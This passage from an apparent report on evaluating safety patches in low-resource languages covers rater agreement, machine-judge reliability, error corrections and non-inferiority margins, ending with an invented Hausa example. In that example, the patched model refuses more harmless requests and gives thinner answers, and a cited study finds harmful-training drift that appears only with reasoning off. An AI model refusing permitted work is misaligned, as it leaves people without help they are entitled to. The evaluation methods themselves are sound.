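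Planted errors show whether raters are paying attention. Kocmi and colleagues replaced part of some translations with random words. ESA raters gave the damaged version a lower score in 86% of cases but highlighted the damage in only 56%, so the scores are the fairer check of attention. Random words are easy to notice, but a wrong case ending would test whether raters can find the kind of fault a patch might cause.

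### Checking whether raters agree

Cohen's kappa, the statistic used earlier to check the Safety Cost judge, has a simple formula:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two Latvian speakers each label the same 200 answers as natural or unnatural, 100 from the original model and 100 from the patched model. They disagree on 10 answers in each set, and each speaker is the one who chose "natural" for five of those 10.

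| Model | Both say natural | Both say unnatural | Disagree | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 0 | 10 | 90% | −0.05 |
| Patched | 45 | 45 | 10 | 90% | 0.80 |

For the original model, each rater said "natural" 95 times. By chance, both would say "natural" in 0.95 × 0.95 of cases and "unnatural" in 0.05 × 0.05, so chance agreement is 90.5%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. For the patched model, each rater said "natural" 50 times, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.80.

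The first kappa is low because nearly all the answers got the same grade, so the raters would have agreed on most of them by chance. They were no less careful than they were the second time. The low kappa doesn't cast doubt on the finding that most of the original answers were natural, but the raters' few complaints were unreliable, since neither rater confirmed any of the other's five.

The Yoruba fluency ratings had this problem. Many raters gave most sentences a 4 or a 5, which lowered Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that also works for scales and for more than two raters. Evaluators should therefore publish the full table of counts and calculate agreement over all versions together, which gives a kappa of 0.75 in the invented example.

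In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), two people judged answers from six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. They agreed perfectly on which answers were refusals, with a kappa of 1.00 for every model and language, but kappa for helpfulness ranged from 0.64 to 0.98. High agreement on refusals is therefore not evidence that the same raters can reliably detect less helpful answers.

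Agreement on marked errors requires a different calculation, because raters also choose where each error begins and ends. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses a version of Krippendorff's alpha designed for this.

Raters should judge some answers twice. If they contradict themselves, the instructions or the task may be too hard. If each rater is consistent but they disagree with one another, they may have different standards, perhaps because they speak different dialects. Evaluators should report this disagreement, because a majority vote would hide it.

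### Large evaluations and what they cost

*PARIKSHA* was the largest human evaluation of multilingual models its researchers knew of in 2024. Native speakers wrote 20 questions in each of 10 Indian languages, half of them about local culture and the rest about health and finance. Workers for Karya, an Indian data company that recruits in rural and marginalised communities, used their phones to judge answers from 30 models. Three workers completed each of the 21,690 comparisons and 8,640 ratings, for a total of about 91,000 judgments.

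The average kappa was 0.54 for comparisons and 0.49 for ratings. Agreement was lower on the cultural questions. When the same two answers reappeared in reverse order, raters gave the same verdict over 90% of the time.

The pay was 10 rupees per item, and an item took about five minutes, so the hourly rate was 120 rupees, or roughly $1.40 at the time. Watts and colleagues describe this as several times India's minimum wage. If the rate applied to every judgment, the whole evaluation cost about $11,000 in wages. But the judgments cover only 20 questions per language. A patch evaluation compares far fewer models, so the same effort can cover many more questions.

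In the WMT25 task, people rated answers from 16 models to 46 questions in 10 languages, or about 7,400 answers. It reports neither cost nor rater agreement, and without agreement figures readers can't tell how much of a small gap between models comes from the raters. It also left out questions that drew overly long answers. A patch evaluation should keep such questions, because thinner answers may show most clearly there. WMT26 (2026) ran a new edition of the task in 24 languages, including Yoruba and Bhojpuri, and limited it to models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, about the size of the models in many patch studies.

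Evaluations in African languages have been smaller and cheaper. For *TukaBench*, three native speakers in each of six languages, including Hausa, Yoruba and Amharic, labelled 250 answers as refused, deflected or harmful. The 4,500 labels cost $900, at $0.20 each.

Very small studies often can't show which model is better. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (Arabov and Khaybullina, 2026), native speakers of Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia, scored three models. The best model averaged 3.28 and the worst 2.22, but with samples of only 11 and 9, even that gap could have been due to chance.

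Evaluating a patch on 200 prompts, with three versions and three raters, requires 1,800 ratings. This would take 27 hours at 54 seconds per rating, the time translators needed for short passages, or 150 hours at *PARIKSHA*'s five minutes per item. A pilot will show which estimate is closer.

### Paying and protecting raters

Hourly pay is fairer than pay per answer and gives raters less reason to rush. At $0.20 per label, a rater who takes one minute on each earns $12 an hour, and one who takes four minutes earns $3. *AfriSyCo* (2026), a study of six African languages, used unpaid volunteers as reviewers, but they only had to check 36 short templates. A developer who wants 50 hours of careful work from the few people qualified to do it should expect to pay professional rates.

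Capability cost is a loss on harmless requests, so most raters in a patch evaluation never need to see harmful text. Evaluators can keep the harmful prompts in a separate study with its own volunteers. Watts and colleagues used GPT-4 instead of human raters for their safety test. This spares people from reading harmful text, but a machine judge may misread text in the languages where safety is weakest, so a small human check is often still necessary.

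The people who do that check should see examples of the material before they agree to take part, and be able to skip an item or stop without losing pay. Short sessions and access to counselling are sensible too. A rater needs only the refusal and a brief description of the request to judge how well the refusal reads, so someone else can remove the harmful answers first.

Raters' privacy needs extra care in small communities. *PARIKSHA* recorded raters explaining their choices aloud, which helps to reveal misunderstandings. But in a language with a few thousand speakers, colleagues might recognise a rater's voice, so written comments are safer.

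## When a language model can stand in for native judges

Three native speakers may need 150 hours to grade the answers used to evaluate a patch in one language, while a language model can grade them in minutes. The languages whose speakers are hardest to recruit, where a model judge is most tempting, usually also have little digital text, so the model may know them poorly. For example, a model that can't write natural Hausa may fail to detect unnatural Hausa in another model's answers.

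### How researchers check their judges

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, the survey mentioned in the previous section, searched an archive of language-technology papers as it stood in November 2025. Of the 650 papers that mentioned machine judges, 33 used one to evaluate text in a multilingual or low-resource setting. Fifteen of those relied on a single family of models, which in ten cases was OpenAI's GPT.

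In 23 of the papers, the researchers compared the language model judge with people or an answer key, but not always in the languages they used it to judge. One team built a judge for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese but checked it against human ratings only in English. Eight papers made no such comparison, and three of those used the judge on low-resource languages, including Nepali and Yoruba. The only sub-Saharan African languages in any of the papers were Maasai, Swahili and Yoruba.

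The survey ends with a checklist for researchers who use a machine judge. In substance, it asks them to:

- consider whether a simpler measure would work as well, and whether to use it alongside the judge;
- consider what a wrong verdict could lead to in the field where people will use the model;
- report results from several judges or a panel;
- name the languages, say how well resourced they are, and check both the judge's verdicts and its general ability in each one;
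- give a margin of error for each language;
- have people grade at least some answers in every language, and allow for disagreement between them;
- report how they chose these people, how well they know the language and the subject, and any payment or conflict of interest;
- consider cultural bias as well as language.

A patch evaluation also needs a check that the judge is reliable on both the old model's answers and the patched model's, because a judge that is reliable on one model's answers may misjudge the other's.

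### Whether verdicts depend on the language

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave five judges, including GPT-4o, the same correct answers across a total of 25 languages. They measured how well each judge's verdicts on an answer agreed across languages, using Fleiss' kappa with each language treated as a rater. They report an average kappa of about 0.3, but their published scores average only 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5. Consistency was particularly poor in low-resource languages such as Telugu. Neither larger models nor multilingual training reliably improved it.

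Some of these kappas understate how consistent the judges were. As in the Latvian example in the previous section, kappa can be low just because nearly all the verdicts are the same. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers to reading questions and had a kappa of 0.14, which implies that its verdicts in two languages differed only about 4% of the time. Llama-3.3, however, was seriously inconsistent. It accepted 79% of the same answers and had a kappa of 0.07, which implies that its verdicts differed about 31% of the time.

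Every answer in the test was correct, so the test can't show whether the judges would notice a bad one. A judge that approved everything would have been perfectly consistent. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) measured both accuracy and consistency on six other datasets and found kappas of about 0.20 to 0.55 for its basic judge. The most consistent verdicts were right only 56% of the time.

Fu and Liu found that asking GPT-4o to explain its grades raised its kappa on the reading questions from 0.25 to 0.32, with smaller gains elsewhere. They also tried a majority vote among three open models, which was more consistent than the worst of the three in eight of ten comparisons but more consistent than the best in only two. A vote is therefore useful mainly to a developer who doesn't know which judge is best.

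Inconsistent scoring between languages does the most harm when an evaluator compares the capability loss in Hausa with the loss in English. A judge that is always too strict in Hausa may still detect a change between two versions of a model compared in Hausa alone, but not if it can barely tell good Hausa from bad.

### Judges that missed bad writing

The Bashkir study by Arabov and Khaybullina shows how badly language model judges can miss differences in writing quality. Three small open judges, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, graded texts by six models on a scale of 1 to 5, and three native speakers graded 100 of the texts. The speakers agreed fairly well (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.69 to 0.77). The judges' scores correlated with the speakers' at 0.46 for grammar, 0.33 for coherence and 0.16 for language correctness, and the last of these could easily be chance.

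The judges also used a narrower range of scores than the speakers. Across the six models and three criteria, the judges' average scores ranged from 1.89 to 2.89, while the speakers' ranged from 1.16 to 3.82. On language correctness, the judges put GPT-2 base, a model from 2019, slightly ahead of the much larger YandexGPT-5-Lite (2.66 to 2.56), while the speakers put YandexGPT far ahead (3.82 to 2.33). Comparing texts in pairs didn't solve the problem. Mistral-7B won a larger share of its comparisons than YandexGPT, although the speakers preferred YandexGPT on all three criteria. Arabov and Khaybullina suspect that the judges favoured longer texts, but didn't test this.

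Larger judges might do better, since these three had learned mainly from Russian and English. But the six models differed greatly in quality, which should have made them easier to judge. Two versions of one model would usually be much more alike.

*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) also offers discouraging evidence. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and a human annotator graded 1,238 answers on two criteria, and their chance-corrected agreement (kappa) was only about 0.1. The annotator's scores averaged 0.05 on both criteria, while Gemini's averaged 0.57 and 0.51. Nearly all the human scores were zero, which lowers kappa, but that doesn't explain why Gemini's averages were about ten times as high.

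The wording of a judge's instructions also affects how well its scores match human scores. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) tested open models as judges of translations involving African languages, and their scores correlated with human scores at 0.22 to 0.46. The same style of prompt produced the best result with Gemma and the worst with Aya, so a prompt that works for one judge may not work for another.

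Reward models, which score answers during preference training, have a similar weakness. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe et al., 2026) puts reward models' accuracy in low-resource languages at 49% to 50%, no better than chance. A developer who uses one to evaluate a patch in such a language may be measuring noise.

### Where agreement was good

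Machine judges have also agreed well with people in several languages, including some low-resource ones. The table below includes the Korean and Chinese checks from the Safety Cost study, described earlier.

*WAXAL* (2026), a collection of African speech recordings, tested Gemini 3.1 Pro as a judge of whether automatic transcripts kept the meaning of the correct ones. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) asked members of five African communities to score how well AI-generated stories fitted their culture, and compared their scores with those of GPT-5.5 and four other judges.

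| Language or community | What the judge assessed | Agreement with people | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | Which answer is more helpful | Kappa 0.63 | Yoon and colleagues |
| Chinese | Which answer is more helpful | Kappa 0.65 | Yoon and colleagues |
| Akan | Meaning kept in a transcript | Correlation 0.74 | *WAXAL* |
| Amharic | Meaning kept in a transcript | Correlation 0.68 | *WAXAL* |
| Luo | Cultural fit of a story | Correlation 0.82 to 0.89 | *Toward Cultural Alignment* |
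| Hausa | Cultural fit of a story | Correlation 0.67 to 0.80 | *Toward Cultural Alignment* |

None of these results shows that a judge can recognise natural writing. The transcript judge had a correct version to compare with, and the Safety Cost judge was told to ignore style. Good results in one language also don't carry over to others. GPT-5.5's correlation with the community's scores for cultural fit was 0.70 for Hausa but only 0.28 for amaXhosa. For Xichangana, the judges scored the stories 35 to 45 points higher than the community did. The Xichangana raters agreed poorly among themselves, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

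Two studies offer better evidence on language quality. In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test of grammar and translation, the average score of three model judges correlated at 0.78 with the average of three people. The model judges agreed with one another more than the people did (0.82 against 0.69), but this is weak evidence of accuracy, because models that learned from similar text may make the same mistakes. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) compared GPT-5.2 with native speakers of ten African languages. Their average scores were closest for coherence and naturalness, with larger gaps in Yoruba and Zulu, but similar averages don't show that GPT-5.2 and the speakers found fault with the same answers. GPT-5.2 usually gave lower scores than the speakers, so evaluators can't assume that all model judges score too high, as the Igbo judge did, and simply subtract the difference.

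A developer can also train a judge. *MENLO* (2025) trained a Llama model on human ratings of how native-like answers were in 47 language varieties. The model's ratings agreed with human ratings about as well as the human raters agreed with one another. The dataset has 81,014 annotations, or about 1,700 per variety, which is almost as many as the 1,800 ratings in the patch evaluation described earlier. Training a judge therefore makes more sense for a developer who expects to patch the same language repeatedly.

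### Correcting for the judge's errors

Even an unreliable judge can be useful if the evaluator knows how often it is wrong. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Suppose a judge catches a share s of disfluent answers and wrongly flags a share f of fluent ones. If the true share of disfluent answers is t, then

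share flagged = s × t + f × (1 − t)

Solving for t gives

t = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

For example, a judge catches 60% of disfluent answers and wrongly flags 15% of fluent ones. It flags 24% of the answers before a patch and 27% afterwards. The true rates are

before: (0.24 − 0.15) / (0.60 − 0.15) = 20%

after: (0.27 − 0.15) / (0.60 − 0.15) = 26.7%

The apparent rise of 3 points is therefore a true rise of nearly 7. The judge's errors shrink the measured change, as a language identifier's errors do.

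Dividing by 0.45 more than doubles both the estimated change and its margin of error, so the correction doesn't make the change easier to distinguish from chance. The error rates are also estimates, which adds more uncertainty. Lee and colleagues calculate that, with a judge that correctly grades 90% of good answers and 70% of bad ones, estimating a single rate to within 5 points either way can take about 200 human-graded answers, even if the judge grades unlimited answers.

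### When the patch changes the error rates

The calculation above assumes that the judge makes the same errors on both models. A patch can easily make this assumption false. If the old model's bad Hausa contained obvious grammar mistakes and the patched model's merely sounds translated, the judge may miss more of the patched model's bad Hausa.

Suppose the judge flags only 45% of the patched model's disfluent answers and still wrongly flags 15% of the fluent ones. The 27% it flagged then implies a true disfluency rate of 0.12 / 0.30, or 40%, so the patch did three times as much damage as the first calculation suggested. Or suppose the judge still flags 60% of the disfluent answers but, because of the patched model's formal tone, wrongly flags 20% of the fluent ones. The true rate is then 0.07 / 0.40, or 17.5%, and the patch has made the model slightly more fluent.

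Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the mix of good and bad answers changes, provided that the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is good. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, objects that these errors often depend on which model wrote the answer. He had two judges mark biology answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. He measures a judge's quality by J = s − f, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's for one judge, and 0.18 and 0.53 for the other. Applying a judge's error rates on one model's answers to both models produced a confident estimate in the wrong direction.

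Two versions of one model should resemble each other more than Gemma and Qwen do, but the developer can't know that the judge's error rates match without measuring them on both. If the judge is weak, this requires speakers to grade many answers. In the example above, suppose speakers grade 200 randomly chosen answers from each model, and the judge grades many thousands. The table gives approximate 95% margins of error for the change in disfluency.

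| Method | Margin of error, in points either way |
|---|---|
| Corrected judge, one shared set of error rates | 2, if the rates really are equal |
| Corrected judge, separate error rates for each model | 17 |
| Speakers' grades alone | 8 |
| Speakers' grades adjusted with the same judge | 7 |
| Speakers' grades adjusted with a judge that catches 95% and wrongly flags 5% | 4 |

The shared correction looks by far the most precise because its margin of error leaves out the risk that the error rates differ. With separate error rates, using the judge gives a less precise answer than the speakers' 400 grades alone.

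The last two rows use a method called PPI++, which Fiedler found more dependable:

estimate = speakers' rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate in the sample)

For each model separately, the speakers' grades provide the basic estimate, and the judge only adjusts for a sample that happened to contain unusually many or few bad answers. A good judge can halve the margin of error, and a poor one does little harm because its weight λ is close to zero.

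### Validating a judge before using it

Neither the Hausa study nor the RefusEU study checked its judge against native speakers. A developer who wants to avoid this gap can proceed as follows:

1. Choose the judge, its exact version, the prompt and the criteria before seeing any results from the patched model. Give the judge and the speakers the same question, such as "Would a native speaker find this answer unnatural?"
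2. Fix the threshold. For example, the judge might have to catch at least 80% of disfluent answers from each model and wrongly flag no more than 10% of fluent ones. It should also agree with each speaker about as often as the speakers agree with each other.
3. Pick at least 200 prompts at random and collect answers to them from both the old and the patched model. Two speakers grade all the answers without seeing the model names or the judge's verdicts, and a third settles disagreements.
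4. Publish the judge's agreement with the speakers for each language, criterion and model, along with the full counts and margins of error. An average over ten languages could hide a failure in Hausa, and an average over criteria could hide a judge that recognises helpful answers but not natural ones.
5. If the judge passes, have it grade the remaining answers and combine the results with the speakers' grades, using PPI++. If it fails on one criterion, use only the speakers' grades for that criterion.

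With 200 answers per model, the error rates will still be rough. If 40 of the answers are disfluent and the judge flags 32 of them, its measured detection rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 65% and 90%. Similar measured error rates on the two models therefore don't prove that the true rates are equal, which is another reason to prefer PPI++ to a shared correction.

A judge that fails the check can still flag suspicious answers for speakers to read first. Those answers should not be added to the random sample, because they would make both models look worse than they are. The developer should repeat the check for every new patch, since it may introduce faults that the judge has not been tested on.

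## Deciding whether a measured drop is real and acceptable

Once speakers or a reliable judge have marked the answers, the developer has a score from before the patch and one from after it. If the score fell, the developer must decide whether the loss is real and whether it is small enough to accept.

### Comparing the answers one question at a time

Both versions of the model should answer the same questions, and the evaluator should record which answers changed. In this invented example, a model answers 500 Hausa questions before and after a patch:

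| | Right after the patch | Wrong after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 240 | 60 |
| Wrong before | 40 | 160 |

The model lost 60 right answers and gained 40, so its score fell by 4 points, from 60% to 56%. If L and G are the shares of questions lost and gained, D is the drop (L − G) and n is the number of questions, then

95% interval = D ± 1.96 × √[(L + G − D²) / n]

Here the interval runs from 0.1 to 7.9 points. It just excludes zero, so the drop is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

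An evaluator who kept only the two totals would have to treat them as results from separate sets of questions. The interval would then be 4 points plus or minus about 6, which includes zero. The paired comparison is more precise because both versions mostly get the same questions right and the same ones wrong.

In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) recommend a one-sided version of McNemar's test (1947), which uses only the answers that changed. If the patch did no harm, each change is as likely to be a gain as a loss. A fair coin lands heads at least 60 times in 100 about 2.8% of the time, so the Hausa result is decent but not overwhelming evidence of harm. The researchers used the test on compressed models, and in one case it detected an average drop of only 0.79 points over about 25,000 questions.

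Evaluators should publish how many answers went from right to wrong and how many went from wrong to right, as well as the change in score, because many answers can change while the score stays the same. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. In 145 of them the two scores were identical, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right. In the most extreme case, 17% of the answers went from right to wrong and 17% went from wrong to right.

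### How many questions a small drop needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs roughly

n = 7.85 × share of answers that change / drop²

If a fifth of the answers change, detecting a 2-point drop takes 7.85 × 0.2 / 0.02², or about 3,900 questions. Detecting a 1-point drop takes four times as many. The table applies the formula to some of the tests described earlier, again assuming that a fifth change.

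| Test | Questions | Smallest drop with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Global PIQA, one language variety | 100 | 12 points |
| INCLUDE, Estonian | 224 | 8 points |
| INCLUDE, Lithuanian | 534 | 5 points |
| Estonian exams | 1,614 | 3 points |
| LaoBench, public questions | 5,000 | 2 points |

Most tests in low-resource languages are therefore too small to detect a 2-point loss. Until the developer runs a trial, they can only guess what share of answers will change. That share was typically 12% in Singh's comparisons, and post-training changed about 17% of Gemma 4's results on the grammar pairs that Chen and Jumelet used. If only a tenth of the answers change, half as many questions are enough.

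Writing tests are often smaller still. With 50 prompts marked acceptable or unacceptable, a test is likely to detect only a drop of about 17 points or more. In the RefusEU writing test, chance would typically change a difference by about 0.2, so a drop must be about 2.8 times that, or 0.56, to have an 80% chance of detection. The Lithuanian drop of 1.28 in task fulfilment easily exceeds this, but the English drop of 0.32 does not.

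Even these figures may be optimistic. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual formulas give error bars that are too small when a test has fewer than a few hundred items, and provides software for methods that suit small tests better.

### Why "no significant drop" is not enough

Suppose the developer had asked only 100 Hausa questions, and the model had lost 12 right answers and gained 8. The drop would again be 4 points, but the interval would run from −4.7 to 12.7. The developer could truthfully report no significant drop, even though the patch might have lowered the score by 12 points. A smaller test makes this reassuring result more likely.

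To claim that a patch does little harm, the developer has to rule out a large loss. Before seeing any results, the developer sets a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest acceptable drop. Medical researchers use the same method to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one. The patch passes if the upper end of the 90% interval for the drop is below the margin. A patch whose true loss equals the margin has about a 5% chance of passing, because a 90% interval leaves 5% above its upper end.

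If the patch truly changes nothing, the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of passing is

n = 6.18 × share of answers that change / margin²

If the true loss is zero, the margin is 2 points and a fifth of the answers change, the developer needs about 3,100 questions. For example, a model that loses 320 right answers and gains 300 on 3,100 questions has dropped by 0.6 points. The upper end of the interval for that drop is 1.97 points, just within the 2-point margin, so the model passes. If the true loss is 1 point, only 1 point of the margin remains, and the developer needs about 12,400 questions.

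Singh gives the same formula for showing that a score has changed by less than the margin in either direction, but used that way it has only about a 60% chance of success, not 80%. The formula works better for a safety patch, where we need to rule out a drop larger than the margin but not an improvement.

A drop can be real and still acceptable. If its 90% interval runs from 0.3 to 1.7 points, the model has almost certainly got worse, but the drop is within a 2-point margin. The patch in the 500-question example fails even a 5-point margin, because the upper end of its 90% interval is 7.3 points.

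*Closing the Social-Semantic Gap* (2026), a study of shortening users' prompts, applied a non-inferiority test to 121 pairs of answers scored by a machine judge. An ordinary test found no significant difference, which is weak evidence that there was no loss. But the researchers had set a margin of one point, or 6.7% of the scale, and the non-inferiority test ruled out a loss that large. Studies rarely set such a margin. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none had set a numerical margin in advance.

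A test that is too hard can let a harmful patch pass. If a model guesses every answer before and after the patch, its expected score stays the same, so it will pass any margin if there are enough questions. Guessing also adds noise. If a model guesses afresh among four options each time, an average of 37.5% of its answers will switch between right and wrong from one run to the next.

The same margin also allows more damage in a model whose initial score is closer to chance. The developer can adjust for this as the normalized tax does. Flawed questions allow more damage within the margin too, because they shrink the measured drop.

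### Random answers, repeated training and related questions

A model can give different answers to the same question. Kübler and colleagues reran an unchanged model, and between 1.3% and 2.8% of its results flipped, depending on whether they also changed the software or hardware. Evaluators should therefore compare repeated runs of the unpatched model before comparing it with the patched one.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this a null test. He trained models on good or harmful medical advice and measured how their behaviour changed. Scores for the unmodified model differed by up to about 3 points between servers. The reasoning setting mattered much more. A model trained on mostly harmful advice looked unchanged when it reasoned before answering, but with reasoning switched off, it gave the desired answer 30 points less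 often on questions about self-interest. Kaplan tested for unsafe tendencies, not language ability, but a patch could plausibly damage a model's Hausa in only one mode, so developers should test every mode that users will have.

Asking each question several times and averaging the scores reduces the randomness. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example with 198 questions, in which collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce randomness, because that changes the behaviour the test is meant to measure.

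Repeating the same questions can't make up for having few of them, however. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on all similar questions. With enough repeats, a developer can know almost exactly how a model does on 100 Hausa questions and still not know how it would do on another 100. Users will ask questions that aren't in the test, so the interval has to include the uncertainty that comes from testing only a sample of questions.

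Results also vary by chance from one training run to another. One run is enough to judge the particular model a developer will release. A claim that a type of patch harms Hausa needs several runs with different seeds, because it's about models the developer hasn't trained yet. If three runs lose 1, 2.5 and 4 points, the average loss is 2.5, but the 95% interval for that average is −1.2 to 6.2, however many questions each model answered. A developer who wants to release the best of the three should choose it with one set of questions and test it with another, or luck will make it look better than it is.

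Related questions provide less information than the same number of independent ones. MGSM, a maths test, has 2,500 questions, made up of 250 problems repeated in ten languages. Miller found that accounting for this overlap raised the standard error of a model's score from 0.86 to 1.62 points, so the 2,500 questions provided only as much information as about 700 independent ones. Questions about the same text, or prompts made from the same template, need the same adjustment. Kaplan used six paraphrases of each question and treated each group of six as one unit. Software such as *evalci* (2026) can make these adjustments.

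### Testing many languages at once

If a harmless patch is tested in 12 languages at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46% when the results are independent. The Holm correction reduces this risk by comparing the smallest p-value with 5% divided by 12, the next smallest with 5% divided by 11, and so on. *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) applied it to 40 comparisons between English and other languages after compression. In one, the other languages lost 2.1 points more than English, with an interval from 0.7 to 3.5. The interval excludes zero, but the corrected p-value was 0.068, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

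A stricter threshold also makes real damage easier to miss. Non-inferiority tests don't need one if the patch has to pass in every language, because a patch that does unacceptable harm in one language still has only about a 5% chance of passing there. But a good patch may fail in some language by chance. If it has an 80% chance of passing in each of 12 languages, it has only a 7% chance of passing in all of them. Raising its chance of passing in all 12 to 80% would take about 7,000 questions per language instead of 3,100.

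Pooling results across languages makes small losses easier to detect if many languages share them, but it can hide a large loss in one. Suppose a developer asks 500 questions in each of ten languages, and 100 answers change per language. The table shows how often chance alone would produce a result at least as bad.

| True pattern | All languages pooled | Worst language, corrected for ten tests |
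|---|---|---|
| One language loses 8 points and the others nothing | 11% | 0.04% |
| Every language loses 2 points | 0.09% | Not significant |

The developer needs both tests because each misses a loss that the other detects. Kübler and colleagues recommend a similar combination for different benchmarks. Kaplan's trial run shows the same danger within one language, since an overall score for seven tendencies didn't move even though two of them changed clearly.

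An average over many languages can be precise even when the scores for individual languages are not. Chen and Jumelet calculate a standard error of at most 0.5 points for their averages over 101 languages, but their test has only 21 pairs in Bengali, where a score of 80% would have a standard error of about 9 points. Pooling languages reduces random error, but it doesn't correct errors caused by flawed questions.

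### Who should set the margin

Companies publish little about how much loss they accept in each language. Meta's description of Llama 3.1, in a copy hosted by NVIDIA, names English and seven other languages, including Hindi and Thai, that "meet performance thresholds for safety and helpfulness". The passage doesn't give the thresholds. Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* says the model was not optimised or safety-tuned for other languages. For Llama 4, Meta lists 12 supported languages for text. Such lists show which languages a company takes responsibility for, but not how much helpfulness a patch may remove in a given language, such as Thai.

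General guidance doesn't settle whether a measured drop is real and acceptable. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, tells evaluators to define their purpose first and to check whether a test has enough questions, but it doesn't cover how to interpret the results. The draft that NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026) does cover analysis and reporting. Statistical guidance can show a developer how to test a margin, but choosing the margin requires a judgement about how much worse an answer may become in return for fewer harmful ones.

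Singh lets whoever runs the test decide how large a drop is acceptable. This is risky for a safety patch, because the team that built it wants it to pass. It would be better for a small panel to decide, made up of people who use the model in the target language, a safety specialist who can explain what the patch prevents, and a manager from outside the team. The panel should see examples of each loss, since "5 points" means little by itself. It should record the margins it chooses, and its reasons, before anyone tests the patched model.

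### A full evaluation of one patch

Suppose a developer has a model that is useful in Hausa but gives harmful answers to 30% of harmful Hausa requests. The developer builds a patch from Hausa refusals and some harmless examples. All details and numbers in this scenario are invented.

Before testing, the developer fixes the following plan:

1. **Versions.** The developer compares the original checkpoint, the patched model, and a twin given the same amount of harmless Hausa training. The patched model and the twin each get three training runs. The first patched run is the candidate for release.
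2. **Tests.** Hausa speakers write 800 knowledge questions, 600 everyday requests and 300 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Two other speakers check that the 300 really are harmless. There are also 500 harmful requests. The developer locks away another 600 everyday requests in case the patch needs a second attempt.
3. **Raters.** Two speakers judge whether each everyday answer reads naturally, and two others code how fully it helps. In each case, a third settles disagreements. None of them know which model wrote which answer. The three versions need 7,200 ratings, which could take between about 110 and 600 hours. Separate volunteers check the answers to harmful requests.
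4. **Margins.** The panel allows a loss of 4 points in accuracy, 5 in natural Hausa, 5 in helpfulness, and 10 in the share of harmless lookalike requests that the model answers. The fall in harmful answers must be at least 20 points. The patch has to meet every condition.

Harmful answers fall from 30% to 4% (90% interval for the fall: about 23 to 29 points), so the patch meets the safety condition. Automatic checks find no loops or change of language. The table below gives the other results. Its row for natural Hausa covers only the 560 requests that all three versions answered in intelligible Hausa.

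| Test | Before (%) | Twin (%) | Patched (%) | Drop and 90% interval | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.0 | 61.5 | 61.0 | 1.0 (−1.3 to 3.3) | 4 | Pass |
| Natural Hausa | 82.0 | 81.4 | 80.9 | 1.1 (−1.5 to 3.6) | 5 | Pass |
| Helpfulness | 65.0 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 7.0 (4.5 to 9.5) | 5 | Fail |
| Lookalike requests answered | 96.0 | 95.7 | 91.0 | 5.0 (2.2 to 7.8) | 10 | Pass |

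The model now refuses more of the lookalike requests. The interval shows that this loss is real, but the panel had decided to accept a loss of that size. Fluency passes because the interval rules out a 5-point loss. Helpfulness fails, and testing more requests probably wouldn't change that, because the best estimate of the loss is already beyond the margin.

The codes show that refusals of everyday requests rose only from 12 to 24 out of 600, but full answers fell from 300 to 246. For example, the patched model might tell the shopkeeper in Kano, in excellent Hausa, to buy rat traps, but not explain where to put them. The twin lost only 1 point of helpfulness, so the safety data account for about 6 of the 7 points the patched model lost. The other two patched runs lost 5.5 and 8 points, so an unlucky seed probably doesn't explain the drop.

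The developer doesn't release the patch. Good fluency can't compensate for the missing help, and the panel doesn't widen the margin after seeing the result. The developer adds full answers to harmless requests to the training data and retrains the model. It then repeats all the tests, using the locked-away requests to measure fluency and helpfulness.

If the harmful answers were too dangerous to leave in place until a better patch was ready, the panel could approve a temporary release. It should then tell Hausa speakers that the patch failed the helpfulness test and lowered scores by about 7 points, and set a date for replacing it.
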